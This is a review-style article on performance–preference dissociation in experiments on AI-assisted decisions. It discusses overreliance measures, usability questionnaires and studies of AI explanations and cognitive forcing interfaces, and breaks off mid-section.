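# Performance–preference dissociation in AI-assisted decision experiments

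## What the dissociation is and how it is measured

Performance–preference dissociation is a mismatch between how well people perform with a design and how favourably they rate it or whether they choose it. Human-factors researchers described it in the 1980s in work on mental workload for NASA, and usability researchers debated how common it is for the next two decades. It has since appeared in experiments on AI-assisted decisions, where the design that best stops people from accepting wrong advice is sometimes the one they like, trust or want to use least.

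In most of these experiments, a participant works through a series of cases, such as loan applications or medical images, and an AI system suggests an answer to each. Some of the suggestions are wrong, often because the researchers made them so. The participant gives a final answer to each case and at the end fills in a questionnaire about how far they trusted the system, how hard it was to work with, and whether they would use it again. The researchers run the same cases with two or more interfaces. One group might see the suggestion with an explanation beside it, while another has to commit to an answer before the suggestion appears. Each interface gets one score from the decisions and another from the questionnaire, and the two scores may rank the interfaces differently.

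### Following right and wrong advice

A wrong-advice case is a trial on which the AI's suggestion is incorrect. Overreliance means following the AI on wrong-advice cases, and researchers usually report it as a share of those cases. Underreliance means rejecting the AI's suggestion when it is correct. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

Users who rely on the AI in different ways can have the same overall accuracy. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no cases and the AI is wrong on 5. User A always follows it and gets 15 right. User B catches 2 of the 5 errors but rejects 2 of the 15 correct suggestions, so also gets 15 right. User C has noticed that the AI makes mistakes but cannot tell where, and overrules it on 40% of cases at random.

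| | Correct suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions rejected | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0% | 15 |
| User B | 13 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 13% | 15 |
| User C | 9 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 40% | 11 |

A and B are equally accurate, although A's overreliance is 100% and B's is 60%. C's overreliance is also 60%, but its lower rate than A's brings no benefit, because it comes from general suspicion of the AI and C loses accuracy on the cases where the AI was right. A drop in overreliance is therefore an improvement only if underreliance has not risen enough to offset it.

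The general relation is simple. If the AI is wrong on a share *w* of the cases, and a person has overreliance *o* and underreliance *u*, then on yes-or-no cases

accuracy = (1 − *w*)(1 − *u*) + *w*(1 − *o*).

If B's rates stay fixed, B beats A whenever the AI is wrong more than a quarter of the time. When the AI is wrong 50% of the time, B gets 63% right and A gets 50%. When it is wrong 5% of the time, B gets 84% right and A gets 95%. Experimenters choose the error rate, and many set it high to get enough wrong-advice cases to analyse. That choice alone can determine whether a design that makes people sceptical appears to improve accuracy.

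When participants see the AI's suggestion from the start, the researcher can observe only whether their final answer agrees with it. A participant who would have made the same mistake without the AI is still counted as overrelying on it. Researchers commonly address this by adding a comparison group that works without the AI, or by asking each participant for an initial answer before showing the suggestion. Asking for an initial answer gives cleaner data but changes the task, because committing to an answer first may make people less willing to defer to the AI.

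A person can also follow wrong advice for good reasons. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers for Microsoft, use Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's 2023 distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the suggestion was correct, and strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. In Fok and Weld's example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is a good strategy, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. By that standard, User A may have behaved sensibly if A's accuracy without help is below 75%. Passi and colleagues note that most studies grade by outcome and assume that every output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. That assumption fits a yes-or-no diagnosis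 far better than a page of generated text or code.

### What the ratings measure

A subjective rating is a user's own score for satisfaction, trust, usability, difficulty or willingness to use a system again. The simplest instrument is a single Likert item, a statement such as "I trusted this system" with five or seven degrees of agreement. Single items are quick and easy to read, but researchers can't tell from one answer whether the question measured anything stable.

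The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in 1986, has ten statements, each rated on a five-point scale of agreement. Favourable statements, such as that the system was easy to use, alternate with unfavourable ones, such as that it was cumbersome. The scorer subtracts one from each answer to a favourable statement, subtracts each answer to an unfavourable statement from five, and multiplies the sum by 2.5 to get a score between 0 and 100. One statement covers how confident the user felt, but none covers whether the user's answers were correct. Adding a step before each decision can therefore lower an interface's score for complexity, while any resulting improvement in decisions does not directly raise it.

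The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, measures how demanding a task felt. Users score mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original procedure, they also compare the six items in pairs to give each a weight, but many later studies skip this step and take an unweighted average. High scores mean a heavy load, the reverse of the usability scale. The performance item records the user's own opinion of how well they did, so someone who has accepted five wrong suggestions without noticing may well rate their performance as good.

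Many researchers write their own satisfaction questions instead of using standard questionnaires, and the quality varies a good deal. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, gathered the raw data of 73 studies of computer interfaces and found that only 12 of 106 satisfaction measures were standard questionnaires. They computed Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a questionnaire's items agree with one another and has a maximum of 1. Standard questionnaires averaged .81, and none fell below .73. Homemade ones averaged .74, but the worst scored .21, and six of the 20 fell below the usual minimum of .70. A questionnaire that noisy will correlate poorly with performance regardless of what users felt.

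### Inversion and decoupling

The word "dissociation" covers a strong claim, inversion, and a weaker one, decoupling. In an inversion, the design with the better results gets the worse ratings. The best-known case with AI advice is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make a person think before accepting an answer. In a decoupling, ratings do not predict results in either direction. A designer who picks the best-liked interface will pick the wrong one under an inversion, and will do about as well as choosing at random under a decoupling.

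Decoupling is also much harder to show, because a small study can easily miss a real correlation. The studies in Hornbæk and Law's collection averaged 32 participants. With that number, a correlation must reach about .35 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and most correlations in this field are smaller. Finding no significant correlation in one such study is therefore weak evidence that ratings and results are unrelated.

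Researchers support these claims with three kinds of evidence, which are not interchangeable: a difference between the average ratings of two designs, a correlation across people between rating and performance, and a direct choice between designs.

Suppose three users of a demanding design score 75%, 80% and 85% and rate it 2, 3 and 4 out of 7, while three users of an easy design score 65%, 70% and 75% and rate it 4, 5 and 6. The averages show a clear inversion, since the demanding design has higher accuracy (80% against 70%) but a lower rating (3 against 5). Yet within each group, the users who scored higher also gave higher ratings, and the correlation is +1. Pooling all six users gives a correlation of −.2. A correlation within one design shows which of its users are more satisfied, so it cannot replace a comparison of average ratings, which shows which design satisfies users more, or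 be replaced by one.

The design with the higher average rating may also not be the one most people choose. Suppose ten people try both designs. Seven rate the easy one a single point higher, and three rate the demanding one four points higher. The demanding design's average rating is then half a point higher, even though seven of the ten people prefer the easy one. In experiments where each participant sees only one design, the ratings also don't reflect a comparison. A person who calls an interface tiresome may still choose it on learning that the alternative lets more errors through. Hornbæk and Law found an average correlation of .49 between ratings and choices in the ten studies where they could compare the two. This means that ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in choices, though Hornbæk and Law call the correlation reassuringly large.

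### Workload and usability research before AI advice

Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, defined dissociation as a case where one of two versions of a task gives better performance but feels more difficult. To explain why this should happen, their report for NASA starts from the multiple resources model, which holds that people have several separate and limited pools of mental capacity, for instance one for seeing and another for hearing, or one for perceiving and thinking and another for responding. Two tasks can be done at once with little loss if they draw on different pools, but they interfere with each other if they draw on the same one.

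Performance depends on all of this. They argued that a person's report of effort depends on less of it, because people can only report what has passed through working memory. The report therefore reflects the total effort invested, but largely not whether two tasks were competing for the same pool. If the theory is right, two easy tasks done together should feel harder than one hard task, even when people perform them better. Earlier experiments had found that pattern when people kept a cursor on a moving target. In one of them, a display that predicted the cursor's path improved control, but operators rated the workload higher than their performance would have suggested, since they now had two things to watch. The theory also implies that anything that leads people to try harder should both improve their results and raise their ratings of difficulty.

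Yeh and Wickens tested this in three experiments that combined the cursor task with a memory task, in which people hold a short list in mind and judge whether a new item belongs to it. As predicted, performance and felt workload rose together as people invested more effort. But the demands of responding affected people's ratings as much as those of perceiving and thinking, although the theory had predicted a smaller effect. In their 1988 article, *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, they narrowed the first condition to tasks on which extra effort improves performance. Checking an AI's suggestion is often such a task, so an interface that gets people to check more has a good chance of raising both accuracy and ratings of difficulty. Higher difficulty ratings don't necessarily mean that people dislike the interface, since people sometimes enjoy hard work.

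According to the same report, dissociation is the exception. Subjective measures and performance generally correlate fairly well across a wide range of tasks, and people usually describe the tasks they do badly as harder.

Usability research, which studies how well people can work with computer interfaces, reached a similar question by studying preference. Bailey (1993) argued that people can perform well with a system they dislike and badly with one they like, and that designers should treat performance and preference as separate goals. Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring usability*, reviewed 57 published papers and found that the performance and preference data favoured the same interface in about three-quarters of the cases. Counting by pairs of interfaces, Nielsen (2001), in *First Rule of Usability?*, reported 113 comparisons and a correlation of .44 between measured performance and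 stated preference. An update to that column gave a correlation of .53 for websites. Even the higher value leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Nielsen advised watching what people do and asking for their preferences only after they have used a design, because people comment on a design's surface when they have only looked at it.

In a quarter of cases, users favoured the worse interface or the data were inconclusive, which is still a lot. Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens wrote about such cases in *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them* (1995), which later researchers on driver assistance cite for the term "preference-performance dissociation". Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) then challenged the optimistic reading in *Measuring Usability*, which shares its main title with Nielsen and Levy's paper. They had 87 people solve 20 information-retrieval tasks about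 programming problems and found a negligible correlation between the time a person took and the quality of the solution. They recommended measuring effectiveness (accuracy and quality), efficiency (mostly speed) and satisfaction separately, and not expecting any of them to predict the others.

Hornbæk and Law could settle at least part of this by analysing raw data. Nielsen and Levy had worked from published papers, most of which gave too little statistical detail to show more than the direction of an effect. Hornbæk and Law requested the data from 386 studies from 2003 to 2005. They received 92 data sets and could use 73, about a fifth of what they had requested, so the sample may be biased by who chose to share. They scored every measure so that higher meant better.

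| Pair of measures | Studies | Average correlation (95% interval) | Share of studies with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 54 | .247 (±.059) | 87% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 45 | .196 (±.064) | 81% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 39 | .164 (±.062) | 86% |

Preference and performance often agree, but only weakly. The correlation that matters most for AI advice, between effectiveness (getting things right) and satisfaction, is also the weakest. It is .164, which means that satisfaction accounts for under 3% of the variation in effectiveness. People's error rate was about 13% with the interfaces they preferred and 18% with the others. Hornbæk and Law offered both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading of their numbers, but the two readings differ little on the dissociation. Inversions were a minority in ordinary interface research, but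 satisfaction was still a poor substitute for measuring errors.

Nielsen's correlation of .44 was probably so much higher partly because of the unit of analysis. He compared pairs of interfaces, which averages out differences between individual users. Hornbæk and Law correlated satisfaction and performance person by person for each interface, so differences in how generously people rate add noise. The timing of the ratings also affects the correlation. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, examined 90 usability tests and found correlations of .44 to .60 between measures at the level of single tasks. The correlations fell to between .16 and .24 when they used satisfaction ratings from the end of the whole test. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings* describes an experiment in which people's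 confidence during use predicted their performance better than the ratings they gave afterwards. If an experiment on AI advice measures trust or satisfaction only once, at the end, those ratings are therefore less informative about performance than earlier ratings would be.

Hornbæk and Law also separated two kinds of error. Mistakes made along the way, such as a missed click or a wrong menu, correlated with speed at .441, while mistakes in the finished work, such as a new bug in edited code, correlated with speed at only .155. Users also judged their own accuracy poorly. In the six studies that asked, the correlation between actual and self-assessed accuracy averaged .22 and was not reliably different from zero. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a mistake in the finished work. It takes no extra time, and participants who get no feedback leave the session unaware of it, so the error is unlikely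 to lower their rating, although they do notice the effort of checking.

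## The 2020 experiments on explanations and self-reported trust

A common proposal for reducing overreliance is having the AI system explain its suggestions so that people can tell when one is wrong. Around 2020, researchers often evaluated these explanations by asking users how much they trusted the system or by testing whether users could predict its answers. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared both methods with people's actual decisions and found that neither reliably predicted them.

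Predicting the AI's answer from its explanation is a proxy task that stands in for the actual decision task, in which people answer the question themselves and can use the AI's suggestion. Proxy tasks are a sensible idea because someone who understands a system should be able to predict it. But people have to study the explanation to do a proxy task, whereas in a decision task they can skip it and simply accept or ignore the suggestion.

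### The nutrition experiments

Buçinca and colleagues used the same material for both tasks. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question each time was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI made mistakes on six of the plates, at the same points in the series for every participant.

The AI's explanations were either inductive or deductive. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and left the participant to draw a conclusion from them. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either type could expose a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example plates revealed the error. In another, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon when the plate held beets and apples. Each participant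 worked through 12 plates with examples and 12 with ingredient lists, and the order varied.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people gave their own answers. Of these, 65 saw the AI's suggestions with explanations, 19 saw the suggestions alone and 18 worked without the AI.

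| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredient lists | Decision task: examples | Decision task: ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | – | – | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | – | – | 63% | 48% |

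People preferred the examples in the proxy task, where they predicted the AI's answers, but preferred the ingredient lists when making decisions. They predicted 64% of the AI's answers correctly with both types of explanation, yet in the decision task the examples helped them catch more of the AI's errors. A designer who relied on the proxy-task ratings would have chosen the better explanation for catching errors, but only by luck, because the ratings collected during real decisions favoured the ingredient lists.

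The reason for the reversal is uncertain. Participants in the proxy task rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making decisions found the lists too much work to check and accepted the suggestions instead, or that they took the extra thinking as a sign of a more competent AI. Neither idea has direct support, because the study did not measure mental demand in the decision task. A simple dislike of effort can't explain the result, because people making decisions preferred the explanation that the proxy-task group had found harder.

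Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers concluded that talking through each decision made people engage with the explanations, much as a cognitive forcing function would. Members of the group tested such functions directly the following year. Their conclusion is plausible, but the students also differed from the online workers in other ways. Although many of the students found errors easier to identify from the examples, they agreed more often with wrong suggestions that came with examples, the opposite of the online result.

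### Inversion on errors, no clear difference overall

When the AI's advice was wrong, people followed it 52% of the time with the ingredient lists and 37% of the time with the examples. These overreliance rates follow from the figures in the table because each question had only two answers. Yet people trusted the lists more and preferred them. The same 65 people used both types of explanation, so their ratings compare the two, and their direct choices agree with the average ratings.

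Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between examples and lists, so there is no inversion on this measure. With the AI wrong on a quarter of cases, the figures in the table imply about 74% accuracy with examples and 73% with lists. If people's rates of reliance stayed the same, lists would lead to higher accuracy whenever the AI was wrong on fewer than one case in six. The preference for lists therefore had little bearing on how many questions people got right, which fits a decoupling.

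People who saw either type of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw only its suggestions (3.56 against 3.17) and got more answers right (74% against 68%). The accuracy difference is less certain than its p-value of .02 suggests, because the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent observations.

The inversion also depends on few cases. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions with each type of explanation, and on average caught about 1.9 of them with examples and 1.4 with lists. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results, which makes a chance result less likely.

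A more serious problem is that the participants knew little about nutrition. Those without the AI got 46% of the answers right, slightly worse than guessing. Those given ingredient lists were right in 48% of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. Some of the apparent overreliance was therefore probably ignorance, and the examples may have helped by supplying information about the food. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%, slightly more than people with explanations did.

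### Explanations that raised acceptance without raising accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem throughout the earlier literature. They listed eight studies, including the nutrition experiment, in which explanations had improved people's performance, but people working with the AI did not beat the AI alone in any of them. When the AI is much better than the person, an explanation that persuades people to agree will improve their results just as well as one that helps them judge.

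They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, around 100 per condition, to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Everyone who had the AI's help saw its suggestion and a confidence percentage. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

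On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% and the AI scored 84%. People shown the AI's suggestion and confidence averaged 89%, and with an explanation added, the average was 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence percentage alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. But on the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved performance by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious to people.

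The ratings did improve with one kind of explanation. A researcher wrote or selected it by hand, and it included an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw it called the AI's help useful, against 57% of those who saw only the confidence percentage. The shares were 65% and 49% on the book reviews, and 63% and 45% on the LSAT questions. Accuracy did not rise with these ratings, so the two were decoupled. Bansal and colleagues did not plan these comparisons in advance or test them for significance, and they asked about usefulness, which is not quite the same as trust.

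An explanation may not need much content to have this effect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) borrowed the idea from an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to jump the queue for a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher mentioned being in a rush, and 93% if the only reason given was having to make copies.

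Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

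Groups of ten are too small to establish much, and Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive results. Choosing the salad was neither right nor wrong, so the experiment measured acceptance, not accuracy. The placebo explanation also had some content, since it included an assurance that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that assurance.

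Bad explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. The two results are compatible because users can check a poor explanation of an image against the image itself, but have nothing to check a vague sentence about an algorithm against.

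### Later tests of examples and highlighted features

The AI systems in these experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Buçinca and colleagues simulated theirs, and Bansal and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Bansal's team wrote the LSAT arguments by hand because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones. Current language models write such arguments easily, which makes the concern more relevant. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible long-form explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

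Later experiments disagree about whether examples help people catch errors. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes a Microsoft Research study in which 26 people guessed strangers' incomes or professions. Each person used both example explanations and feature explanations, which show how much each word or fact contributed to the AI's answer. Accuracy was about 71% with examples on both tasks, compared with 61% and 64% with features. Eleven people preferred features, 10 preferred examples and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred features did better with examples. This is a performance–preference dissociation, although the study was small and exploratory, and participants had to think aloud.

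Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found no such benefit when 274 people identified birds from photographs. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Average final accuracy was between 63% and 67% in all four groups, and was highest without explanations. When the AI contradicted a correct initial answer, participants kept their answer 89% of the time without an explanation, 84% with features, 79% with examples and 73% with both.

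The difference probably comes from what the examples contained. In the Microsoft study, each example included the true answer and the AI's answer, so people could see when the AI had failed on similar cases. Casolin and colleagues showed two similar birds without labels, which could make a wrong suggestion look more plausible but could not show people the AI's past mistakes. Examples therefore vary too much to recommend or reject as a group. Later experiments found that some explanations reduce overreliance, mainly when they make the AI's answer easy to check.

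The warning about proxy tasks has held up better. Casolin and colleagues included a proxy task, in which examples appeared to make the AI's suggestions easier to predict, but the examples were also associated with more reliance on wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors alongside confidence and trust, and finds that the best kind of support depends on the task.

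### Whether experts would get more from explanations

One objection is that short online tasks underestimate how much explanations help. An online worker with ten minutes and nothing at stake has little reason to study an explanation, while a doctor has both a reason to study it and the knowledge to spot a flaw. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to experts in high-stakes work. Low motivation is a less convincing reason for their findings, because they told workers after each answer whether it was correct and paid them for accuracy. On the reviews, they also paid a bonus that workers could not earn by copying the AI, though such incentives don't make up for a lack of expertise.

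The evidence from dermatologists is more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024), explanations in dermatologists' own terms increased both their trust in the AI and their confidence in their diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller et al., 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

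The gain was statistically significant but small, and the design may have inflated it. The dermatologists always saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed, so a second look could account for some of the improvement. Still, trust and accuracy may well rise together for experts who can judge the content of an explanation. Both studies compared explanations with no explanations, the same comparison on which trust and accuracy agreed in the nutrition experiment. Neither tested whether dermatologists, given two kinds of explanation, would prefer the one that helps them catch more errors.

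## The 2021 cognitive forcing experiment

A designer can add a cognitive forcing function, such as a delay before the AI's suggestion appears, instead of improving the AI's explanations. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three interfaces of this kind. They helped people reject wrong suggestions but did not improve accuracy over all cases. The evidence that people liked or trusted these interfaces less is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

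### Origins in medicine

Cognitive forcing comes from research on misdiagnosis. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could prevent many of them by learning to monitor their own thinking. Typical forcing steps are a checklist, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative.

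Teaching doctors about bias in advance has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained about bias made fewer diagnostic errors, and a study in which training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors. The evidence is more favourable for steps doctors take while making a decision. The systematic review *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) found that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently helped, although the reviewers wanted better methods and more varied samples before making firm recommendations.

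Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice using dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, analytical thinking. They suspected that people seldom analyse each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general view of its competence. A forcing step should get people to compare the explanation with the case in front of them.

### The task and the six conditions

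Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove from a list of about ten, and its replacement from another list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would choose the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

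A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates, which was already low in them. The interface listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could catch the mistake by noticing that an ingredient was missing from the list.

The right replacement was much harder to work out without help. The researchers scored the flavour similarity of two ingredients as the number of flavour molecules they share divided by the number found in either. They ranked the candidates by the harmonic mean of this score and carbohydrate reduction, which is high only when both are high, and counted only the top-ranked candidate as correct. Nobody could calculate this ranking from a photograph, so the choice of which ingredient to remove better measures whether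 people were thinking for themselves.

| Condition | Type | What the participant saw |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Comparison group | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | Simple explainable AI | The suggestion at once, with recognised ingredients and four replacements scored for carbohydrates and flavour |
| Uncertainty | Simple explainable AI | The same, with the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure |
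| On demand | Cognitive forcing | The suggestion and explanation only after clicking a button |
| Update | Cognitive forcing | The suggestion and explanation only after giving an initial answer, which the participant could then change |
| Wait | Cognitive forcing | A message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds, then the suggestion and explanation |

Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, with a different condition in each block. The first meal of each block was for practice, and three of the other 12 came with wrong advice. Participants could also be randomly assigned to three exploratory designs, but the paper leaves out their results.

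The researchers recruited 260 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 for about 15 minutes, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches. They excluded 49 people who, in more than 55% of the questions, chose to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate, and another 12 who saw only exploratory designs, which left 199. Excluding the 49 was reasonable because their accuracy was zero, but they made up almost a fifth of the sample. Excluding people based on their answers after assignment could bias the comparison if some designs led to more careless answers than others.

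Buçinca and colleagues predicted that forcing would improve performance on wrong-advice cases and therefore overall. They also predicted that the more acceptable people found an interface, the worse they would do on wrong-advice cases. One reason was a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but learned more from active teaching.

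### Fewer errors accepted, the same overall accuracy

| | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, wrong-advice cases | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, wrong-advice cases | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Overreliance in choosing what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
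| Other mistakes in choosing what to remove, wrong-advice cases | – | 27% | 26% |

On meals where the AI gave wrong advice, people without the AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while those with simple explanations found it only 8% of the time. Cognitive forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to wrong advice. Other mistakes stayed at about the same rate, so people who stopped following the AI mostly chose the right ingredient. The improvement from forcing was statistically significant and moderately large (d = .66, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation).

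Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% for the choice of what to remove, but the drop from 30% to 26% for the two choices together was not significant. Some of this overreliance was probably participants' own error, since those without the AI chose wrongly in 51% of these cases.

Forcing did not lead to better decisions overall, contrary to the second prediction. If the AI's advice was wrong in a quarter of the cases, the averages imply that people were right in about 72% of the other cases with simple explanations and about 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people slightly less accurate when the advice was correct, which nearly cancelled out their gain when it was wrong. At those rates, simple explanations would lead to better decisions overall if the AI were wrong in fewer than about one case in five. That threshold is rough because the five-point loss comes from rounded averages,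 and the researchers did not report a test of it. Someone who copied every suggestion would have chosen the right ingredient 75% of the time, well above any group's average.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which works best. They may also work for different reasons. In the on-demand design, participants could answer without seeing the suggestion, so a wrong one could not mislead them. In the update design, they had already committed to an answer before seeing the suggestion. The wait design gave them time to form an answer but added half a minute per meal.

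Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, discussed findings of this kind in a 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. She admitted feeling disappointed when the solution to an important problem is to interrupt people, but questioned whether that was fair. Her larger worry was that a "stop and think" result can hide differences in why people were careless and in how they react to the interruption. She argued that the harder problems are those in which people reason deliberately from mistaken beliefs. In the comments, she suggested treating the effect of a forcing function as an estimate of how much paying attention matters and using it as a baseline for more elaborate designs.

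In the 2021 experiment, more than half of the damage from wrong advice remained even when people had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or give their own answer first, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole problem. Comparing new explanations with a plain 30-second wait would also make tests of them fairer, because an explanation that beats an immediate suggestion may have worked only by slowing people down.

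### What the ratings show

After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each measure was a single item.

| Statement | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Cognitive forcing | Simple against forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" | – | 3.91 | 3.72 | Not significant |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | Not significant |
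| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | Not significant |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Significant |

Participants found the forcing interfaces more complex. Trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but neither difference was significant, and the difficulty ratings were almost identical. On this evidence, participants did not dislike the forcing designs, which they rated on average above the midpoint of the preference scale and about half a point higher than working without the AI.

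A small real difference in trust or preference remains possible. The test for trust corresponds to a p-value of about .09. If the true difference is 0.19 points, a study in which each person rates one design would need roughly 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. This experiment had only about 220 blocks with AI advice, although many people rated two designs, which makes a difference easier to detect.

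The two statements also measure different things. The trust statement is about the AI's suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Someone who catches more mistakes has good reason to trust the suggestions less, so a fall in trust could be a sign that the forcing design is working. A designer would worry more about whether people are willing to use the system again.

The evidence for a trade-off is correlational. When the AI's advice was wrong, trust and preference correlated negatively with performance, while higher difficulty ratings correlated with finding the right ingredient more often. Trust also correlated positively with overreliance when participants chose what to remove. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people did best in the conditions they preferred and trusted least. They report the direction and significance of these correlations but not their size.

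That conclusion is about designs, but the correlations were probably calculated across people. It is unclear from the methods section whether each data point was one person's block or one design's average. Individual blocks are much more likely, because with only five AI designs a correlation would have to reach .88 to be significant. As the first section's example of two groups of three users showed, a correlation across people can differ in direction from a comparison of average ratings.

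### How trust can predict errors without any effect of design

Suppose everyone uses the same interface. Half of the users trust the AI strongly and follow 80% of its wrong suggestions, while the other half are wary and follow 40%. Trust will then correlate negatively with accuracy when the AI is wrong, even though the interface is the same for everyone.

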